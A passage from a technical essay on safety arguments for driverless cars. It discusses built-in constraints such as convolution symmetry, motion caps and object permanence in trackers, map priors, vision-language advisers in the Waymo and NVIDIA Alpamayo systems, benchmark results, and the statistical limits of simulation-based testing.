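A harder test soon followed. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, made 1,416 realistic videos in which objects disappear from view because something hides them or the camera turns away. Each scene comes in four versions. For example, a ball may roll straight down a path with or without a brick in the way, or change course with or without a brick. The same movement is possible in one version and impossible in another, so a model can't succeed by learning that certain movements look odd.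 The scores were:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | not tested here | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The models' main-set figures are the best of several runs. The held-out set has 344 videos, so random guesses would score between about 45% and 55% most of the time, and the best models did only slightly better than that. These scores are from 2025, and newer models may do much better. Even a high score would need careful interpretation, since *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) warns that benchmark results alone don't distinguish a grasp of physics from a general ability to predict how videos continue.

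For a safety case, the most important result is that V-JEPA's score fell from 98% in simple scenes to 54% in realistic ones. It had learned an expectation that held in the simple scenes, but its score there did not predict the drop. Limited memory may be part of the reason, because V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, and objects in IntPhys 2 often stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests.

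### Symmetries and limits on motion

Convolution is the most successful piece of built-in knowledge in computer vision. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of the image and uses the same weights everywhere:

y(p) = Σₖ w(k) · x(p + k)

where x is the image, p a position, k a step within the patch and w the weights. If the whole image moves by s, the new image is x(p − s) and the new output is Σₖ w(k) · x(p + k − s), which is y(p − s). The output simply moves by the same amount. This is true for every image and all possible weights, so no amount of bad training data can break it.

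It also leaves the network much less to learn. A layer that connected every pixel of a one-megapixel image to every position in an equally large output would need 10¹² weights, while a convolution with three-by-three patches needs nine. Without convolution, a network would have to learn separately what a pedestrian looks like on the left and on the right.

However, the guarantee covers a whole network only if every layer preserves the symmetry, and many networks have layers that don't. These layers keep only every second output to save time. In the simplest case, a bright spot at position 4 then survives, but one at position 5 disappears. In 2018 Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss found that moving an image by a single pixel could change how well-known convolutional classifiers labelled it.

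Some symmetries hold for only some of the things on a road. If engineers force a network to give the same answer for an image and its mirror image, this works for pedestrians and dogs. But the network can then never distinguish a sign that orders drivers to keep left from one that orders them to keep right, no matter how much data it is trained on.

Engineers can build in limits on motion in much the same way. A network that forecasts another car's path could output any number u, which a fixed formula turns into an acceleration:

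a = 8 · tanh(u)

Since tanh(u) always lies between −1 and 1, the acceleration never exceeds 8 m/s² in either direction. For a car travelling at 15 m/s, every possible forecast distance for the next second is between 11 and 19 metres. Henggang Cui and colleagues at Uber used this approach in 2019. Their network predicted acceleration and steering, and fixed equations of motion turned these into a path, so the system could never forecast a car sliding sideways into a parking space.

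Cars do slide sideways on ice, though, and a crash can accelerate things far beyond any normal limit, as happened to the pedestrian in the Cruise case. Suppose a forecasting system assumes that nobody on foot moves faster than 4 m/s, and a collision throws someone at 10 m/s. After half a second, the person could be 5 metres away, but the system would forecast a distance of at most 2 metres.

### Keeping track of people who are out of sight

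A tracker usually estimates the probability that each object it is following still exists. If this probability is r and the detector finds a visible object with probability d, then one missed detection changes r to

r′ = r(1 − d) / (1 − r·d)

If r = 0.95 and d = 0.9 for a pedestrian, the probability falls to 0.66 after one miss, 0.16 after two and 0.02 after three. At ten frames per second, the tracker could delete a pedestrian who has been behind a van for less than a third of a second.

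Engineers can build in object permanence by setting d to 0 whenever something blocks the view. The formula then gives r′ = r, so the probability stays at 0.95 however long the pedestrian is hidden. When a van blocks the view, the lack of a detection is no evidence that nobody is behind it. The method needs only the geometry of the scene, unlike the logical rules for hidden cyclists described earlier.

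The tracker must also allow for movement. If nobody on foot goes faster than 3 m/s, a pedestrian who has been hidden for two seconds is within 6 metres of where she was last visible. The car can plan for every position in that region, which will contain her as long as the 3 m/s assumption holds. After a few more seconds, the region may cover the whole road ahead, and the car must then drive very slowly.

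Permanence has exceptions too, at least for tracking, because the pedestrian may have got into the van. A tracker that never dropped unseen objects would keep reporting people who were no longer on the street, so engineers usually let r decay. If r falls by 2% a second, it halves after about 34 seconds. That may be too long for a person who got into the van, but too short for an officer who has stepped behind a fire engine, because the officer's order still applies.

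A network can instead learn object permanence from examples. In 2021, Pavel Tokmakov and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute trained a tracker on simulated videos, where the position of every hidden object is known. A learned tracker can pick up patterns nobody wrote down, such as how people tend to come out from behind a bus. But it may also lose track of someone in a scene unlike its training data, and nobody can tell in advance which scenes those are.

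### Maps as prior knowledge

A detailed map is the largest store of built-in facts in most driverless cars. It may record the lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights of a whole city to within a few centimetres. The car can use the map to predict where a traffic light will be before its cameras can detect it, and to check whether anything is missing. If the map shows a light that the cameras don't find, the light may be dark or hidden. A car without a map might treat the junction as one that never had a light.

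Waymo is wary of some kinds of built-in knowledge but relies on others. It favours large models because they let data determine what matters, "rather than brittle human priors". But it also calls its maps "a powerful 'prior'", meaning a source of expectations that the car combines with sensor data. It says maps are especially helpful in poor visibility and free the car's computer to process what is new, such as a detour. These two views conflict less than they seem to, because a map holds facts about particular streets, which someone can check and update, while the priors Waymo distrusts are general assumptions about how to interpret a scene.

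A map can still mislead. Suppose a car's map and records imply that a lane is closed one time in 1,000. The perception network then detects a few scattered cones, and this detection is 100 times as likely if the lane is closed as if it is open. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a closure rise from 1:999 to 100:999, or a probability of only about 9%. If the map and records implied closures one time in 100, the same cones would raise the probability to just over 50%.

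Waymo has not said whether its maps contributed to its cars entering closed lanes. The example shows why a developer should check, because a prior that is right about most streets may greatly underestimate the chance of a closure near a construction site. If the system treated the map as certain, the prior probability of a closure would be zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence, so the probability would stay at zero however many cones the car detected. Waymo avoids this extreme by treating the map as one more input alongside its sensors.

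### What a built-in constraint can guarantee

A hard constraint in effect assigns a prior probability of zero to anything that violates it, so it can support a formal guarantee. If forecasts are constrained by a limit on acceleration, no input can produce one that exceeds it, and an engineer can prove this in one line. V-JEPA only tends to predict that objects persist, so a developer would have to measure how reliably it does so and then argue that real streets resemble the test conditions.

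Exact symmetry can also reduce the test data needed for a statistical guarantee. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence for each position, that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 at each of 20 positions in the image. Without symmetry, the detector would have to find about 3,000 pedestrians without a miss at each position, or 60,000 in all. If the network is certain to give the same result wherever a pedestrian appears, 3,000 in all could be enough. The developer would still have to show that pedestrians look much the same in all 20 positions, which isn't quite true if those at the edge of the image are usually closer.

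These guarantees apply to the car's software, and they help on the street only when the constraint is true there. Unlike a learned tendency, which can be wrong occasionally in any situation, a false constraint is wrong every time its exception occurs, in every car in the fleet, and no sensor evidence can correct it.

The harm a built-in constraint does when it is wrong depends on what it rules out. Object permanence prevents the car from concluding too early that nobody is behind the van. If the person has already left, the car slows down unnecessarily. A cap on pedestrian speed prevents the car from considering that someone might arrive sooner, so if a pedestrian exceeds the cap, the car may hit them. Engineers can therefore make a constraint absolute if it only keeps dangerous possibilities open, as long as the car doesn't become so cautious that it blocks the street. If a constraint excludes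 dangerous possibilities, evidence should be able to override it, for example by making very high speeds improbable instead of impossible.

Nearly all the knowledge that engineers have built into systems this way concerns geometry and motion. They can encode object permanence by setting d to 0 behind an obstacle, but nobody has a similar formula for what a crossing guard's wave means.

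## Common sense learned from images, video and text

Nobody has a formula for a crossing guard's wave, but people have photographed, filmed and described such gestures many thousands of times. Vision-language models learn from this kind of material. The model cuts an image into small patches and turns each patch, and each word of the accompanying text, into a list of numbers. It then learns to predict every word wₜ from the image and the words before it, by minimising

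−Σ log p(wₜ | image, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

To predict captions, driving manuals and news stories well, a model has to learn a good deal about their subjects. It may learn from text that an officer's signal overrides a traffic light, and from captioned photographs what an officer looks like, even if no car in the fleet has ever recorded an officer.

Developers can use such a model to provide slower guidance to a fast driving network, to turn camera images into a path by itself, or to help train and evaluate driving networks while running only in the data centre.

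### A slow adviser beside a fast network

Waymo first tried a single model, a research prototype called EMMA that was built on Google's Gemini. It turned camera images directly into objects, road maps and a path for the car, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. But EMMA was poor at spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power. Models of this type can also miss objects or detect ones that aren't there, and their response time varies with the length of their reasoning.

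The design Waymo now calls "thinking fast and slow" has three parts, which Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes:

- The *sensor fusion encoder* combines camera, lidar and radar data and quickly outputs objects and their positions.
- The *driving VLM*, a vision-language model trained using Gemini and adapted to Waymo's driving data, interprets the camera images as a whole.
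- The *world decoder* takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do, and generates the car's path.

Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a system that only looked for free space would drive past. The driving VLM can send a signal that leads the car to turn around or take another route. In its 2026 account, Waymo calls these signals "hints". It says there that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness to drive alone.

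The division also helps with testing, because engineers can check the encoder's objects separately. But Waymo doesn't report in either account how often the hints are right or how much they improve the driving. Its crash record covers the whole system, so it can't show what the adviser contributes.

### An officer waves cars through a red light

Suppose a car approaches a red light at 50 km/h, and an officer in the junction is waving its lane through. Waymo doesn't publish the timing of each step, so the delays here are only illustrative:

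1. The cameras record the light and the officer, and the lidar measures how far away she is. A van or a low sun may hide her hands.
2. After about 0.1 seconds, the encoder reports a red light and a person in the junction, and the car starts to brake. The encoder could miss her or put her in the wrong lane.
3. The driving VLM needs several frames, because a single frame doesn't show a wave. After one second of video and two seconds of processing, it outputs a hint that amounts to "the officer is sending this lane through". The hint is wrong if she was waving to the next lane, or if "she" is a man in a yellow jacket hailing a taxi.
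4. The decoder has to weigh the hint against the red light. Its training data probably contain very many drivers who stopped at a red light and few whom an officer waved through, so it may give the hint too little weight. If engineers increase the weight, false hints become more dangerous.
5. The validation layer compares the path with traffic law. Driving through a red light normally breaks the law, so the layer needs an exception for officers and evidence that the exception applies.
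6. The hint describes a scene that is up to three seconds old, and the officer may since have stopped the lane. The fast network therefore has to confirm that the junction is clear before the car enters.

The delay does little harm here, because the car was stopping anyway. It matters much more when the light is green and the officer raises her hand to stop the traffic. The car covers 42 metres in three seconds and needs another 24 to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so it would have to begin interpreting her signal 66 metres away. If the fast network brakes simply because someone is standing in the junction, about 25 metres is enough, and the car can wait for the hint to find out why she is there.

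The possible mistakes also differ in severity. A car that misses a real wave blocks its lane until the light changes or a remote agent helps, but one that acts on an imaginary wave may drive into crossing traffic. Engineers could accept only hints that make the car more cautious, like the one about the burning vehicle, but the car would then never obey an officer who waves it through a red light.

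### One model from cameras to path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models output a short written reason and then a path. The vision-language model at the core of *Alpamayo-R1* was first trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video, meant to teach it physical common sense. NVIDIA then used 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries and labelled 700,000 video segments with the causes of the driver's decisions.

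To find out whether the reasoning helped, NVIDIA compared the model with a version that produced only a path:

| Measure | Path only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the best of six paths, difficult recorded scenes | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Simulated scenarios in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Simulated scenarios with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance driven per event of either kind | 0.38 km | 0.50 km |
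| Distance per event, counting only encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |
| Computing time per decision | 29 ms | 99 ms |

The clearest gain is that the car left the road less often. The difference in close encounters was about one scenario out of 75, which could easily be chance. The score for encounters that were the car's fault hardly changed.

Another experiment suggests that better reasoning improved safety less than a direct penalty for collisions. When NVIDIA rewarded a small version of the model for good reasoning, its rate of close encounters fell from 6.9% to 5.8%. When NVIDIA also rewarded paths that matched the reasoning, the rate was 6.2%. It fell to 3.7% only when NVIDIA added a reward for safe paths. Manalu and colleagues found that the path an Alpamayo model takes often doesn't match the direction in its written reason, so the reasoning may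 not have produced the gains.

At 50 km/h, a car travels about a metre in the extra 70 milliseconds. The delay can be far longer on weaker hardware. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured about four seconds per path on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer for AI work. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 56 metres in that time. They note that developers often run such a model alongside a lighter one, which makes the design similar to Waymo's.

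NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA reports that it scored 1.50 ± 0.13 in simulations of 913 reconstructed scenes, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for its predecessor. The ranges overlap, so it isn't clear that the larger model drives better. If the score still measures kilometres per event, the new model drove 1.5 km between failures. The scenes were probably harder than ordinary driving, so this isn't a crash rate.

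Training a general model on driving can also erase some of what it learned before. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports that its model avoided this. After training on large amounts of driving data, the model did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and better on spatial tests. Several other specialised models gave invalid answers on some general tests. The developers hope the retained knowledge will help the model in rare situations. That seems plausible, but a model that can answer questions about a rare situation, such as a funeral procession, may still drive wrongly when it encounters one.

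### Teachers and judges in the data centre

A model too large or slow for a car can still train the smaller network that drives it. In *distillation*, the large model t acts as a teacher, and the small model s, the student, learns to reproduce its outputs. In a simple version, training minimises

(1/n) Σ ‖s(xᵢ) − t(xᵢ)‖²

where each xᵢ is a recorded or simulated scene. Nobody has to label the scenes, so developers can use far more of them. Waymo trains its onboard models this way, and NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* recommends Alpamayo 2 Super for the same purpose.

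The student learns only from the scenes that developers give it. If none of them shows an officer overriding a traffic light, the student may never learn what the teacher learned about officers from text. The student also copies the teacher's mistakes.

Large models can also label driving data. Alpamayo 2 Super explained the driver's decisions in 8,000 video clips, and another model scored how similar its explanations were to those of experts. Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.652, while Qwen3-VL, a general model of similar size, scored 0.450. But by default, Alpamayo 2 Super also receives the path the car went on to take, so it explains a decision after the fact, which is easier than making it.

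Waymo uses a third kind of model, the Critic, to find bad driving in recordings and simulations. Waymo argues that without a good critic, the driving software would be "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. If that model misinterprets a gesture, the driving software may respond wrongly and the Critic may not flag the error. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and the judgement of its own experts, who could catch some of these mistakes.

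For a safety guarantee, the main advantage of using the large model offline is that it can't steer a car, so developers have to test only the smaller network it trained.

### Tests of general knowledge

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a language model can recognise scenes in which every object is familiar but the combination is misleading. It begins with two problems reported in Tesla cars. Driver assistance had switched off behind a truck carrying traffic lights, and cars had braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. A monitor for unfamiliar objects may miss such scenes, because traffic lights and stop signs are common in the training data.

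The researchers built similar scenes in a simulator, where the misleading objects made the car stop in dangerous places such as the middle of a junction. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a text description, and a language model checked it for anything that might confuse the car. They concluded that this monitor could recognise such scenes effectively and that its reasons generally agreed with human ones. However, the language model received only the description, so if the detector listed the traffic lights but left out the truck, the model could not detect anything odd. Today's vision-language models take the image directly, which removes this particular weakness.

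A model that is given images may still make little use of them. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models with DriveBench, a set of about 20,000 questions about traffic scenes, and repeated the questions with the images blacked out. On multiple-choice questions about how objects were moving, GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with the images and 59.5% without them. Random guessing would give about 33%, and people scored 93.3%. The questions mentioned which camera had recorded an object and where it was in the picture, which was often enough for a good guess. Qwen2-VL, with 72 billion parameters, scored 60.0% with the images and only 23.5% without. The two models looked equally good on the ordinary test, although only Qwen2-VL depended on the images.

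DriveBench also included images degraded by snow, darkness or a failed camera. Most models answered as usual and mentioned the damage only if it was mentioned in the question. If such a model served as an adviser, it would keep sending confident hints when the camera lens was dirty.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current systems. A more recent study, *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026), found that the benchmark matters as much as the model. The researchers removed the camera image from Impromptu-VLA, an open driving model with three billion parameters. On recorded drives, the error in its predicted paths rose by only 7%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres, because the car's recent movement is usually enough to predict the next few seconds. In a simulator where the model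 controlled the car, the safety score fell by 15%.

The model drove poorly even with the image, colliding in 77% of these dangerous scenarios. Very coarse images lowered its safety score by 32%, about twice as much as removing the image did. But He and colleagues tested only one model, and blanking the cameras had a large effect on the four models that Manalu and colleagues tested.

On a 2026 benchmark of reasoning about unusual driving scenes, the general model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502, while the specialised driving model Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 and its predecessor 0.414. General models have improved since, so broad training seems to help with this kind of reasoning at least as much as specialised training. On LingoQA, an older set of questions about traffic scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 79.2 and the best general model in NVIDIA's comparison scored 72.2, but that comparison didn't include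 GPT-5.5.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorReasoning*, trained eight models on more than 400,000 frames from rare situations, with labels linking the reasoning to the objects that mattered for the decision. The models then predicted paths more accurately and with shorter reasoning, which saved an average of 0.32 seconds per frame. Driving models may therefore benefit more from identifying the right object than from reasoning at length. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) concludes from a range of benchmarks that models still have trouble with motion, interactions between objects and safety-critical reasoning. The near-chance scores on realistic videos of impossible events support this conclusion, though they are from 2025.

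### Generated test scenes

A car might drive for years without meeting an officer beside a burning bus in the snow. Developers can now generate such scenes with a *learned world model*, a network that predicts what the sensors will record next:

xₜ₊₁ ~ p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, aₜ)

Here xₜ is the sensor data at step t and aₜ is the car's action. The driving software receives each generated image and chooses an action, then the world model generates the next image in response. Engineers call this a *closed loop* because the car's actions change what happens next.

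Waymo generates camera and lidar data from a compact description of the roads and road users. Text prompts can change the weather or the time of day. Waymo's simulations total tens of billions of miles. In June, NVIDIA (2026) released OmniDreams, a generative world model for simulating rare situations.

A simulator can produce realistic images even if other road users don't behave realistically. NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim reconstructs recorded drives and can render them from new positions. In the Alpamayo-R1 tests, the other cars and pedestrians followed their recorded paths whatever the simulated car did, even when a real driver would have braked for it. NVIDIA also excluded any event that happened when the car was more than four metres from its recorded route, because the images there might be unreliable. The results therefore don't cover wide swerves around an obstacle. NVIDIA has since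 released simulated traffic that reacts to the car.

Generated images that look perfect to people may still differ from real ones in ways that affect a network. Developers can check this by recreating recorded drives and comparing the network's responses to the real and generated images, but only for scenes somebody has recorded. For the burning bus in the snow, they have to assume that the world model combines fire, snow and police officers correctly.

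Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the street give to any outcome. Then

p_street ≤ p_sim + δ

where p is the probability of a failure. After three million simulated encounters without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that p_sim is below one in a million. But if δ could be as large as one in 1,000, the bound for the street is still about one in 1,000. Further simulation does nothing to reduce δ.

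The overall failure rate also depends on how common each kind of scene is. If scenes of kind k occur fₖ times per million miles and the car fails in a fraction pₖ of them, the total is Σ fₖpₖ failures per million miles. Simulation can help estimate pₖ, but fₖ has to be measured on real streets. The sum leaves out every kind of scene that nobody thought to generate.

A failure in a generated scene is useful even if the simulator isn't very accurate, because engineers can stage the scene on a closed site and check whether a real car fails too. A pass is weaker evidence, because a world model trained on a few typical officers will mostly generate typical officers, which the car may already handle.

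### Whether learned common sense changes the guarantee

An adviser with general knowledge could reduce the number of situations a car mishandles, but it also runs when the car needs no advice, and can then cause new mistakes. Suppose a car mishandles ten unusual situations per million miles, and the adviser corrects eight of them. At 25 mph, a million miles takes 40,000 hours, in which an adviser that assesses the scene twice a second makes 288 million assessments. If one assessment in 100 million leads to a dangerous action in ordinary traffic, the adviser adds about three mishandled situations, and the total falls from ten to about five. If the rate is one in ten million, the adviser adds about 29, and the total rises to about 31.

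The specification gap prevents anyone from proving such an error rate. Sinha and colleagues argue that a robot's safety rules about physical states, such as collisions, have clean mathematical definitions, but rules that depend on what a scene means often don't, and listing them all is infeasible. The adviser adds a component with billions of weights to the part of the system that engineers can't specify.

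Limiting what the adviser may do can still keep some proofs valid. If its hints can only make the car brake harder, a proof that the car never hits the vehicle in front still holds, because extra braking doesn't bring the two closer. But the car may be hit from behind more often, so the hints still need testing.

Statistical evidence can address the worry about specification when situations are only moderately rare, because it can cover the adviser like any other component. If Waymo's fleet, at four million miles a week, met an officer directing traffic once every 10,000 miles, it would have 3,000 such encounters in less than eight weeks. If it handled all of them correctly, its error rate in such encounters would be below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. For a situation that occurs once every ten million miles, the same test would take about 144 years.

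Developers could instead test very rare situations as one group, without listing the kinds in advance. In the earlier long-tail example, 0.2% of scenes were of a new kind, so a random sample of 1.5 million scenes would contain about 3,000 of them. If the car handled all of these well, developers could be 95% confident that it mishandles fewer than one in 1,000 new scenes. A network that only recognises familiar patterns would probably fail this test, so a pass would be fairly direct evidence that the car can apply its knowledge to new situations.

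People can't sort 1.5 million scenes by hand for the test, and a model that sorts them may miss scenes that are new in ways it doesn't recognise. The result is an average, so a car could misread every funeral procession and still pass. Developers would also have to repeat the test whenever they replaced the vision-language model.
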